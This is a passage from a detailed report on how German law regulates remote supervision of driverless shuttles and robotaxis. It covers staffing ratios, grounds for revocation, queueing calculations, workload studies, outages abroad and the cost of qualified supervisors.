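1. For the first three months the shuttles run empty, with one person for every two of them.
2. The shuttles then carry passengers, with one person for every four.
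3. The limit rises to eight if the keeper's records show that a trained person took up at least 95% of requests within 30 seconds.

The figures are only an illustration, but § 9(5) expressly allows an initial ban on carrying passengers or goods. The empty runs would show how often the shuttles signal for help on these streets before they carry passengers. The authority may add conditions at any time, so it could also tighten the limit after complaints or when a new bus lane makes the route harder.

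The authority could prescribe a response time instead of a ratio. The keeper would then decide how many people it needs, and could assign more vehicles to each person as soon as its software improved. However, a headcount is easier to check. The 2021 bill in the Bundestag paper does not expressly list the time of a vehicle's request among the data that keepers must store, so the authority would have to infer the wait from how long the vehicle stood still, or require the keeper to log the requests.

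Similarly, the KBA can attach conditions to the operating permit to guarantee safe operation (§ 4(2) AFGBV), and these would apply nationwide. The manufacturer may also propose a limit in its safety concept, which may contain organisational measures (Annex 1 no. 7.2.2(b)). The annex gives restrictions on the area or the group of passengers as examples, but a maximum number of vehicles per supervisor would fit just as well. Such a limit makes sense if it follows from the product, for instance because the control-room software can show no more than eight vehicles clearly. A condition on the area approval is better suited to differences between a quiet suburb and a city centre.

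An operating area that crosses a state border may have two limits, because each state's authority decides for its own part. If one allows five vehicles per person and the other ten, the keeper would have to constantly track how many vehicles are on each side of the border. It would probably staff the whole area for the stricter limit instead.

### What the authority knows about staffing

An authority can track the size of a fleet quite closely. It may approve an operating area for several identical vehicles together (§ 7(3) AFGBV), and the registration office must inform it of every vehicle added to or removed from the register (§ 11(6)). The keeper reports new and departing staff. If a fleet grows from six shuttles to eighteen while the list of staff stays the same, the authority has good reason to ask about staffing.

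The authority needs the shift plan to see who is working at a given time, because the list does not show this. It can request the plan during the application under § 8(3) and check later under § 9(6), if necessary through a testing organisation.

A supervisor who works for several operations is harder to detect. § 13(6) does not require the keeper to employ the supervisor exclusively, and a control-room company might offer the same engineer to two transport companies in different states. If each company ran ten shuttles, each authority would see one engineer for ten vehicles, although the engineer was responsible for twenty. § 8 does not oblige either company to mention the other job. The KBA might notice, because it learns of every area approval (§ 9(8)) and may ask keepers for the supervisor's name, but no provision requires it to compare the names. An authority can avoid the problem by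 asking on the application form which other vehicles the supervisor will oversee.

### When there are too few people on duty

Three of the grounds for revoking an approval in § 10(1) AFGBV can apply to a shortage of staff:

| Ground | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | The keeper breaches a condition, and the breach can endanger people or the safety and flow of traffic | Eight shuttles per person where the approval allows five |
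| No. 3 | Nobody can guarantee deactivation or release any longer | The control room is empty while shuttles are running |
| No. 4 | The requirements for staff and equipment are no longer met | The only engineer has resigned |

Suppose an approval allows five vehicles per person, and one of three people overseeing fifteen shuttles goes home ill. The keeper should bring five shuttles to a safe stop and park them. If it keeps all fifteen running, the two remaining people have seven or eight each and the keeper is in breach. The keeper could argue that this endangers nobody on an empty road at night, but the argument is risky because no. 1 requires only that the breach *can* lead to danger.

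Once a ground for revoking the approval applies, the authority must revoke it. The 2021 bill in the Bundestag paper also provided that an objection or a court action would not delay the revocation. If the approval covers the whole fleet, all the vehicles must stop operating, including those that had enough staff. The keeper must then have them taken off the register without delay (§ 11(7)), and running them anyway is an administrative offence.

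Such severe consequences may make an authority reluctant to find that a keeper has too few staff. It cannot suspend the approval for lack of staff, but it can use § 9(5) to reduce the number of vehicles that may run at the same time. If the remaining staff can cope with the smaller fleet, there is no longer a ground for revocation. Reducing the fleet can resolve a shortage of assistants but not the loss of a keeper's only engineer, since even a single shuttle needs a supervisor.

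### Why trials need someone on the spot

When autonomous vehicles operate on a test permit, a technical supervisor must monitor them permanently on site ("vor Ort"), which leaves little room for one person to oversee several vehicles. The applicant must explain in a development plan how it will ensure this supervision (§ 16(3) no. 4(c) AFGBV), and the KBA cannot waive the requirement.

A person supervising "on site" does not necessarily have to be on board and could walk beside a slow shuttle or follow it in a car. On a short campus route, one person might even keep two shuttles in view, but could override only one at a time, so it would be hard to show that both were under permanent supervision. According to Bitkom, the permit in practice still requires a responsible person to be physically present throughout, and Bitkom's proposals assume that this person is in the vehicle.

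In February 2026, Bitkom asked for driverless trials to be allowed in two steps. In the first, a keeper could test without anyone on site once the vehicle has its operating permit but before the authority has approved the area. In the second, in the medium term, a test permit alone would be enough, at first for a closed group of users. The association argues that passengers behave quite differently without a supervisor on board, and that companies can test some procedures only under those conditions. It also wants trials to be open to passengers who have not registered beforehand, with additional requirements on information, monitoring and official oversight.

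The first step is fairly easy to justify. The KBA grants an operating permit only once it is satisfied that the vehicle can drive without constant observation, so a supervisor on board adds less than before. But nobody has yet checked whether the vehicle can manage these particular streets. An authority can already achieve something similar by approving the area and banning passengers for the first weeks, but the keeper then has to wait for the approval and learns nothing about passengers.

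The second step would remove more protection, because until the KBA has approved the vehicle, the person on site compensates for the missing proof that it is safe. A remote supervisor could only partly replace this person, since someone in a control room can stop the vehicle but cannot grab the wheel. If the ministry allows driverless trials, it would be sensible to start with one remote supervisor per vehicle and relax this ratio as results come in. Bitkom does not propose a ratio for these trials.

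Its proposal would change only the regulation, § 16 AFGBV. § 1i(1) no. 4 StVG also requires the on-site supervisor, so parliament would have to amend that act too. The amending act of May 2026 left the requirement in place.

Continental, a car industry supplier, also called for simpler monitoring obligations in October 2024, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. It considered widespread testing and series operation conceivable only if the duties were manageable. The complaint is partly justified for trials, but the law does not require permanent monitoring in regular service.

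Trials can still help a company prepare for having one person oversee several vehicles. Nothing in § 16 prevents it from also running a control room where one person answers requests from several test vehicles while a supervisor sits in each. The supervisors on board would keep the legal responsibility and intervene if the control room made a mistake. The company would learn how often requests coincide and how long answers take, and could show these results to the authority when it applies for its first operating area.

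### The position in 2026

No Level 4 operating permit was in force in Germany on 27 April 2026, so no operator had yet staffed a regular driverless service. The KBA told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages that it had approved about 250 test vehicles for Level 3 or Level 4 functions by that date. Each Level 3 test vehicle needs a driver and each Level 4 test vehicle needs an on-site supervisor, so running all 250 at once would require about 250 people.

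According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, public transport companies took part in around 15 trial projects with buses and shuttles, often together with universities. One of them, in Friedrichshafen and Mannheim, ended in early 2026 after 58 months.

Kizilirmak wrote on 25 September 2026 that Level 4 services in Germany were still mostly trials and pilots. A week earlier, the American robotaxi company Waymo had announced test drives in Munich, with a commercial service to follow towards the end of 2027.

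Because of the on-site rule for trials, the ratio in Germany has been one person per vehicle, or more than one where a technician rides along. These trials do not show whether one supervisor can manage five vehicles, even where an operator has completed thousands of journeys with a supervisor on board.

The industry's public demands are also vague on this point. Bitkom's 2026 proposals contain no target for vehicles per person. In the position quoted by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, MOIA, the Volkswagen subsidiary that develops driverless ride services, criticised the density of European regulation only in general terms. The public transport association VDV wrote in March 2025 that the rules on running a service needed to be more specific, and that some of the remaining details required more experience. Staffing is probably one of them.

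When operators announce ratios, the figures will depend on whom they count. Suppose one engineer and four assistants oversee fifty shuttles. The operator can truthfully report fifty vehicles per technical supervisor or ten per person on duty. The second figure is more informative about safety, as long as each of the five is allowed to handle any of the vehicles and has no other work.

An operator needs more employees than are on duty at any one time, because a control room that is open day and night runs in several shifts. In its 2022 cost estimate, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr assumed ten trained employees per operating area. At 35 hours each, they would work 350 hours a week. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, so ten people could barely cover two desks, and not quite that once holidays and illness are included. If those two desks served ten shuttles,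 the operator would have five vehicles per person on duty but only one per trained employee.

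## What workload studies and staffing calculations show

German law sets no ratio of vehicles to supervisors, and no operator in the country has figures from regular service. A keeper planning its first shifts has to estimate the ratio from four quantities: how often a vehicle asks for help, how long each request keeps a supervisor busy, how long a stopped vehicle can wait, and how often requests coincide.

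The frequency of requests and the time needed to handle each one limit how many vehicles one person can supervise. If a vehicle sends a request every two hours and each request takes 90 seconds, a person working without a pause could serve 80 vehicles (7,200 seconds ÷ 90). *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate by Goodall, who assumed one request per 397 hours of driving and five minutes for each. The same calculation gives 4,764 vehicles per person. Goodall calculated that 19,072 operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. But the 397 hours come from the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018. A disengagement, in which the automation switches off or the test driver takes over, is not the same as a request to a control room.

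One person can handle far fewer vehicles when driving them remotely, because each vehicle occupies the operator for the whole drive. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) modelled remotely driven trucks. Losses rose steeply below 0.6 operators per truck. With 0.5 operators per truck, or two trucks per person, the average wait for an operator could still be kept below 20 minutes, which a freight company may accept but a shuttle passenger will not.

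### A worked example with 100 vehicles

Suppose a keeper runs 100 vehicles, each vehicle sends one request every two hours, and a request takes 90 seconds on average. These inputs are invented, and real ones are hard to find. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, all seven American companies he asked refused to disclose how often their assistants help a vehicle. The 90 seconds is at least plausible, since it is within the range Dix and colleagues cite for remote operators.

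The fleet sends 50 requests an hour, which take 4,500 seconds of work in total. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the requests would keep 1.25 people continuously busy. Two people can handle that in principle, but requests arrive irregularly, and some will come while both are occupied.

Call centres estimate the resulting wait with the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang. It needs three inputs:

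- *a*, the load, here 1.25;
- *c*, the number of people on duty, which must be greater than *a*;
- *S*, the average handling time, here 90 seconds.

The formula gives the probability that a request has to wait, and from this follows the average wait over all requests:

X = (aᶜ ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a)

probability of waiting = X ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + X)

average wait = probability of waiting × S ÷ (c − a)

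The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. For two people, X is (1.25² ÷ 2) × 2 ÷ 0.75, or about 2.08. The probability of waiting is 2.08 ÷ (1 + 1.25 + 2.08), or 48%, and the average wait is 0.48 × 90 ÷ 0.75, or about 58 seconds.

| People on duty | Time each is busy | Requests that wait | Average wait | Requests taken up within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 48% | 58 seconds | 63% |
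| 3 | 42% | 16% | 8 seconds | 91% |
| 4 | 31% | 4% | 1 second | 98% |

Adding a third person helps much more than adding a fourth. However, if an authority required the keeper to start handling 95% of requests within 30 seconds, three people would narrowly miss the target, so the keeper would need a fourth.

How long a vehicle can wait depends on the street. If a shuttle blocks a lane that carries 600 cars an hour and two people are on duty, it stands for an average of 148 seconds, including 90 seconds of handling, and about 25 cars queue behind it. With three people on duty, it stands for 98 seconds and about 16 cars queue. More staff could shorten the stop by at most another 8 seconds, because handling still takes 90. The keeper would then do better to improve the display so that staff decide faster.

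Larger fleets need fewer people per vehicle because several people can share the work when demand peaks. For a keeper with ten of these vehicles and one person on duty, the average wait is 13 seconds. Ten such keepers would need ten people for 100 vehicles, while a joint control room would need only three and respond faster. With 16 people for 1,000 vehicles, or about 63 vehicles each, the average wait would fall to about 7 seconds.

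The formula holds only if requests arrive independently and at a steady rate, handling times follow an exponential distribution (many short ones and a few long ones), and anyone on duty can take any request. A steady rate is unrealistic over a whole day. If requests double in the rush hour, the average wait with three people on duty rises from 8 seconds to more than two minutes. Adding a fourth person cuts it to 19 seconds.

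Handling time matters even more in Germany, because § 14(3) AFGBV requires the supervisor to investigate and document each stop. If this work and talking with the passengers bring handling time to three minutes, two people can no longer keep up. With three people, the average wait would be more than four minutes, and the keeper would need five people to get it below ten seconds again.

### One post around the clock

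A control-room post is a desk that somebody occupies whenever vehicles are running. Covering one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. If an employee works 1,600 hours a year after holidays, illness and training, each post needs about 5.5 employees (8,760 ÷ 1,600). The three posts in the example need 16 or 17 employees, or one for every six vehicles.

Breaks raise the number further. May Mobility, an American operator of driverless shuttles, requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Its letter to Senator Markey, which he published, describes a shift of 7 hours 45 minutes with 6 hours 55 minutes of active work. If the 1,600 hours include such breaks, a post staffed without interruption needs about 6.1 employees. The truck company Aurora (2026) uses 12-hour shifts and has its assistants leave the workstation during breaks. A German keeper could not use those shifts,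 since working-time law normally limits a day's work to ten hours.

### When many vehicles stop at once

Averages are most misleading when requests have a common cause. Suppose a network failure stops 20 of the 100 vehicles, and all 20 need attention when the link returns. Three people, all free at that moment, each spend 90 seconds per vehicle, so they reach the last two after nine minutes. The average wait for the 20 vehicles is more than four minutes, compared with 8 seconds on an ordinary day, and any new request joins the end of the queue. The keeper would need ten people to reach every vehicle within 90 seconds.

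A keeper would have little reason to employ ten people for a rare failure. It could instead have staff on call, or build software that identifies the common cause of all 20 stops. Because § 14(3) AFGBV does not prescribe a form for the investigation, one finding about the network could reasonably cover every vehicle stopped by the failure, but the passengers in each vehicle would still need someone to speak to.

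*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) assumes that requests arrive in batches rather than independently, and applies this model to driverless taxis that each cover 70,000 miles a year. With batches of 500 requests, the most extreme setting, a fleet of 1,000 taxis needed no more than 1,000 operators. Very large batches can eliminate much of the staff savings expected from driverless taxis, while smaller batches preserve more of them.

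On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day and sent so many requests at once that a backlog delayed some answers, which added to the congestion.

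*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state's utilities commission, cites figures disclosed by Waymo. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area and stood still for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. In 96% of these cases, the vehicle eventually drove on without having to be retrieved. The remaining cases, up to 64, may have required someone on the spot.

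The 1,593 stoppages caused trouble because they were concentrated in part of the eleven hours. Spread evenly, they would have come to about 145 an hour, which a dozen people could have handled at five minutes each. Emergency dispatchers also rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one of them spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Staffing calculations that count only requests from vehicles leave out these phone calls, which increase when many vehicles need help at once.

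Waymo responded mainly by reducing the demand on its staff. It paused the service during the outage, and afterwards gave its vehicles more information about power failures so that they would cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. Reducing demand is cheaper than holding staff in reserve, but it works only for causes the developers have already seen.

A system failure in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 stopped at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), which cites a traffic police officer. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and sent officers out along with company staff, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). If all 100 vehicles in the worked example stopped like this, three people would need almost 50 minutes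 to get to the last one, even assuming an answer from the control room is enough to move it.

The order in which staff answer requests can also matter. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, which could not move until the first ones did. Erlang C does not account for this. If the vehicle at the front of a jam is twentieth in the queue, answering the other 19 first frees none of them. The control-room software should therefore show which stopped vehicles are blocking others.

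### Experiments with several vehicles

A queueing formula assumes that people are interchangeable and never slow down. Experiments can test whether they do slow down. The relevant experiments concern remote assistance. *Forschungsbedarf Teleoperation*, a report on research needs from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), places the technical supervisor's work in that category.

The experiment closest to the German role comes from Ulm University. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, had 23 people guide simulated vehicles through motorway roadworks. Between one and four vehicles asked for help at the same moment, and participants had 120 seconds to get all of them through. They could keep two requests open but guide only one vehicle at a time. Each participant tried three methods with every number of vehicles:

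| Method | Task load (20-point scale) | Usability (out of 100) | Minimum inputs per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of the paths the system offers | 6.1 | 82.5 | 3 |
| Placing points for the vehicle to follow | 8.0 | 65.2 | 7 |
| Drawing the path with the mouse | 9.7 | 58.5 | 10 |

Perceived effort rose with task load, from 5.5 with one request to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. As the number of requests grew, participants also left more of them unresolved, and vehicles stood unattended for longer. Performance deteriorated fastest when participants had to draw paths, with a sharp rise in missed requests at four vehicles.

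Choosing an offered path is similar to releasing a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes, while placing points is similar to specifying a manoeuvre under § 1e(3) StVG. The results suggest that a fleet needs fewer people if its vehicles usually propose a workable path than if its supervisors have to work out the path themselves. The act permits both, so keepers with fleets of the same size may need quite different numbers of staff.

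When several requests were open, participants directed more than a quarter of their gaze at the second vehicle while guiding the first. If dividing attention like this slows people down, handling times increase as the queue grows, and the real wait is longer than the queueing model predicts. Colley and colleagues did not report handling times that would show whether this happens.

*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), a study by researchers at Coventry University, tested constant monitoring. Its 24 participants watched three to nine simulated vehicles in a suburban setting and had to recognise which ones might need help and pass these on to a separate operator. They understood the situation best with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to report vehicles that needed no help.

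*How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?* (Rogerson, 2025) reports that participants took 13 seconds on average to respond and that performance fell considerably at nine vehicles. The researchers' own abstract is more positive, describing short surges of up to nine vehicles as manageable without significant loss. The abstract deserves more weight than Rogerson's news summary, but a keeper should not plan a normal shift around nine vehicles.

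The Coventry participants' whole task was to watch the vehicles constantly. A German supervisor in regular service does not have to do this, so it would be a mistake to quote five to seven as the supervisor's limit. The number would be relevant to a keeper who chooses to have the fleet watched anyway, or to parliament if it ever allowed trials with remote monitoring.

The result for three vehicles may be more useful in practice, because it suggests that a cautious authority could set the ratio of vehicles to staff so low that underoccupied staff start to stop vehicles needlessly. Better displays can help. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, a follow-up from Coventry, Bogg and Birrell (2026) gave remote operators an indication of how likely a vehicle was to need them, and a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions.

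Colley and colleagues also describe two earlier studies. In the HAVOC project, 15 participants monitored ten automated trucks and had to help in five incidents, two of them by steering remotely. They mostly complained about missing information, such as a view all around the truck. In a control-room design for public transport by Kettwich and colleagues, people worked with six monitors and a touchscreen, and some of the suggested improvements were about having too much information. The number of vehicles a person can manage evidently depends partly on the screens, so a ratio from one control room does not necessarily apply to another.

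German researchers have concentrated more on the workplace than on the number of vehicles per person. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed and evaluated a remote assistance workplace for highly automated vehicles in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2024). Alexandra Nick of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology worked on a theoretical framework for the mental demands of teleoperation, which include frequent switches between contexts and uncertain sensor data. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) has a simulator of a whole control centre, and TUM's *Teleoperations Control Center* lists the number of vehicles per person among the topics the simulator could be used to study.

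### How far simulator results carry over

The Ulm participants were 24 years old on average, played video games for about 13 hours a week and had no experience with remote control. Trained supervisors would probably be faster, but the participants had no passengers to calm, no stop to document and no delay on the radio link. Their mistakes could not hurt anyone, and the vehicles avoided collisions by themselves. A German supervisor has to judge whether a manoeuvre endangers traffic, which takes longer than picking the path that leads out of the roadworks.

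The pace of the work also differs. An Ulm session was about 80 minutes of one task after another. In the worked example with three people on duty, each would be idle for more than half the shift, and for much longer at night. Neither experiment addressed whether someone who has had nothing to do since 2 a.m. still assesses a blocked lane properly at 4 a.m.

The comparisons between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute numbers. In a real control room, too, choosing paths is probably easier than drawing them, and four simultaneous requests probably strain people more than one. The figure of four in the Ulm study refers to simultaneous requests, so an authority would be misreading the study if it used it to write a limit of four vehicles into an approval. In the worked example, a fleet of 100 vehicles would seldom have four requests open at once.

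A keeper can get better data by logging when each of its own requests arrives, when someone takes it up and when the vehicle moves again. A few months of these records would replace every invented number in the example.

### What robotaxi fleets abroad disclosed

Waymo has published the clearest figures. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant. But the company declined to give Senator Markey its actual ratios, which it treats as a trade secret.

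The figure of 43 vehicles per assistant is somewhat high, because some of the 3,000 vehicles are charging or parked at any moment. Distance driven gives a better estimate. The vehicles cover four million miles a week, or about 23,800 an hour. Assuming an average speed of 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 vehicles are moving at a time, or 23 per assistant. The company also provides 400,000 rides a week, so each ride uses at most about 106 seconds of an assistant's paid time, including time spent waiting for requests.

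Chinese companies have disclosed less. Gasgoo, a car industry news service, reported that Pony.ai said in 2025 it was confident of reaching one remote assistant per 30 vehicles by the end of that year. This was a target, and the company had good reason to set an ambitious one because it had investors to persuade. According to the website Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one operator for every three vehicles, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, but have since loosened the rule. The three-vehicle limit was therefore partly a political choice and does not show how many vehicles one person can manage.

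Motional's letter to the senator shows how quickly the work can change. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026 the share was about 6%, because the vehicles had become better at changing lanes and driving around things. A ratio from an older software version may soon be out of date. (These are shares, so they do not reveal whether the total number of requests fell.)

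Assistants can give wrong answers even when the ratio is high. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation into a Waymo vehicle that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after an assistant gave the vehicle incorrect information.

### Why the German job takes longer

A German keeper's staff may not be able to manage 43 vehicles each, even with Waymo's technology. Waymo's assistants mostly answer short questions, and some only check whether a vehicle is clean or occupied. The vehicle meanwhile keeps driving or deciding what to do, and according to Waymo's letter it resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. A German shuttle that needs to cross a solid line, however, has to wait until the technical supervisor approves the manoeuvre.

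German law also gives one role the tasks that American companies divide among different staff. Waymo has a separate team in the United States for collisions, police contact and towing, while about half of its assistants work in the Philippines on simpler requests. Motional's assistants cannot see or hear inside the vehicle, whereas a German supervisor also has to deal with the passengers.

Tesla, by contrast, lets its assistants do more than German law would allow. As a last resort, they may steer a stranded vehicle remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, so that nobody has to drive out to it. A keeper in Germany has to send someone, so its staffing calculation should include the employees who recover vehicles as well as those in the control room.

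German law allows keepers to divide the tasks among assistants, and a large keeper could build a pool similar to Waymo's. Its ratio of vehicles to staff would still be lower than Waymo's as long as every stop requires an investigation and a conversation with the passengers.

### What the degree rule costs

None of the seven companies told the senator that it requires an engineering degree. May Mobility strongly prefers applicants with a bachelor's degree in a related field. Aurora has retrained some of its former truck drivers. Motional's training takes about 60 days. Waymo tests colour vision and spatial recognition and certifies its assistants for each type of request.

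The German rule adds roughly €212,000 a year to the cost of one post staffed for all 8,760 hours, based on the hourly rates in the transport ministry's 2022 cost estimate. The post costs about €494,000 with engineers, at the €56.40 rate for highly qualified staff, and about €282,000 with assistants, at the €32.20 rate for medium-qualified staff. These rates are several years old and leave out night supplements. The higher rate may also be too high for supervisors who are state-certified technicians.

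| Fleet and staffing | Cost per year | Cost per vehicle and hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 vehicles, three engineers | €1,482,000 | €1.69 |
| 100 vehicles, one engineer and two assistants | €1,058,000 | €1.21 |
| 100 vehicles, three people without the degree | €846,000 | €0.97 |
| 10 vehicles, one engineer | €494,000 | €5.64 |
| 10 vehicles, one person without the degree | €282,000 | €3.22 |

For the large fleet, using assistants removes two-thirds of the extra cost of employing only engineers, leaving 24 cents per vehicle and hour. A driver in every vehicle would cost €32.20 per hour at the medium rate, so the degree rule has little effect on whether such a service is profitable. Bitkom warned in 2021 that the qualifications would make driverless passenger transport uneconomic, but this is convincing only if each person can oversee very few vehicles. At five vehicles per person, an engineer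 costs €4.84 more per vehicle and hour than somebody without the degree, which is a real burden for a new service.

Dividing the work between an engineer and assistants lengthens waits, which a comparison of wages does not show. Suppose 5% of the 50 hourly requests are technical faults that only the engineer should investigate, at ten minutes each. If the engineer handles only faults and two assistants take the other requests, the average wait is about seven minutes for a fault and 49 seconds for an ordinary request. Three engineers sharing all the requests would avoid much of this delay. It would be sensible for the engineer to help with blocked lanes when no fault is open, but an assistant must then be able to take over that work when a fault comes in.

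A keeper with a small fleet gains nothing from assistants as long as one person can handle all the requests, because that person has to be the engineer. During the engineer's breaks, the keeper must provide a second engineer or park the vehicles. Sharing a control room would help more than abolishing the degree requirement. Five keepers with ten vehicles each could jointly employ one engineer and one assistant per shift, provided both had completed the manufacturer's training for every model in the five fleets. The average wait would be about 10 seconds, and the cost would fall from €5.64 to €1.77 per vehicle per hour.
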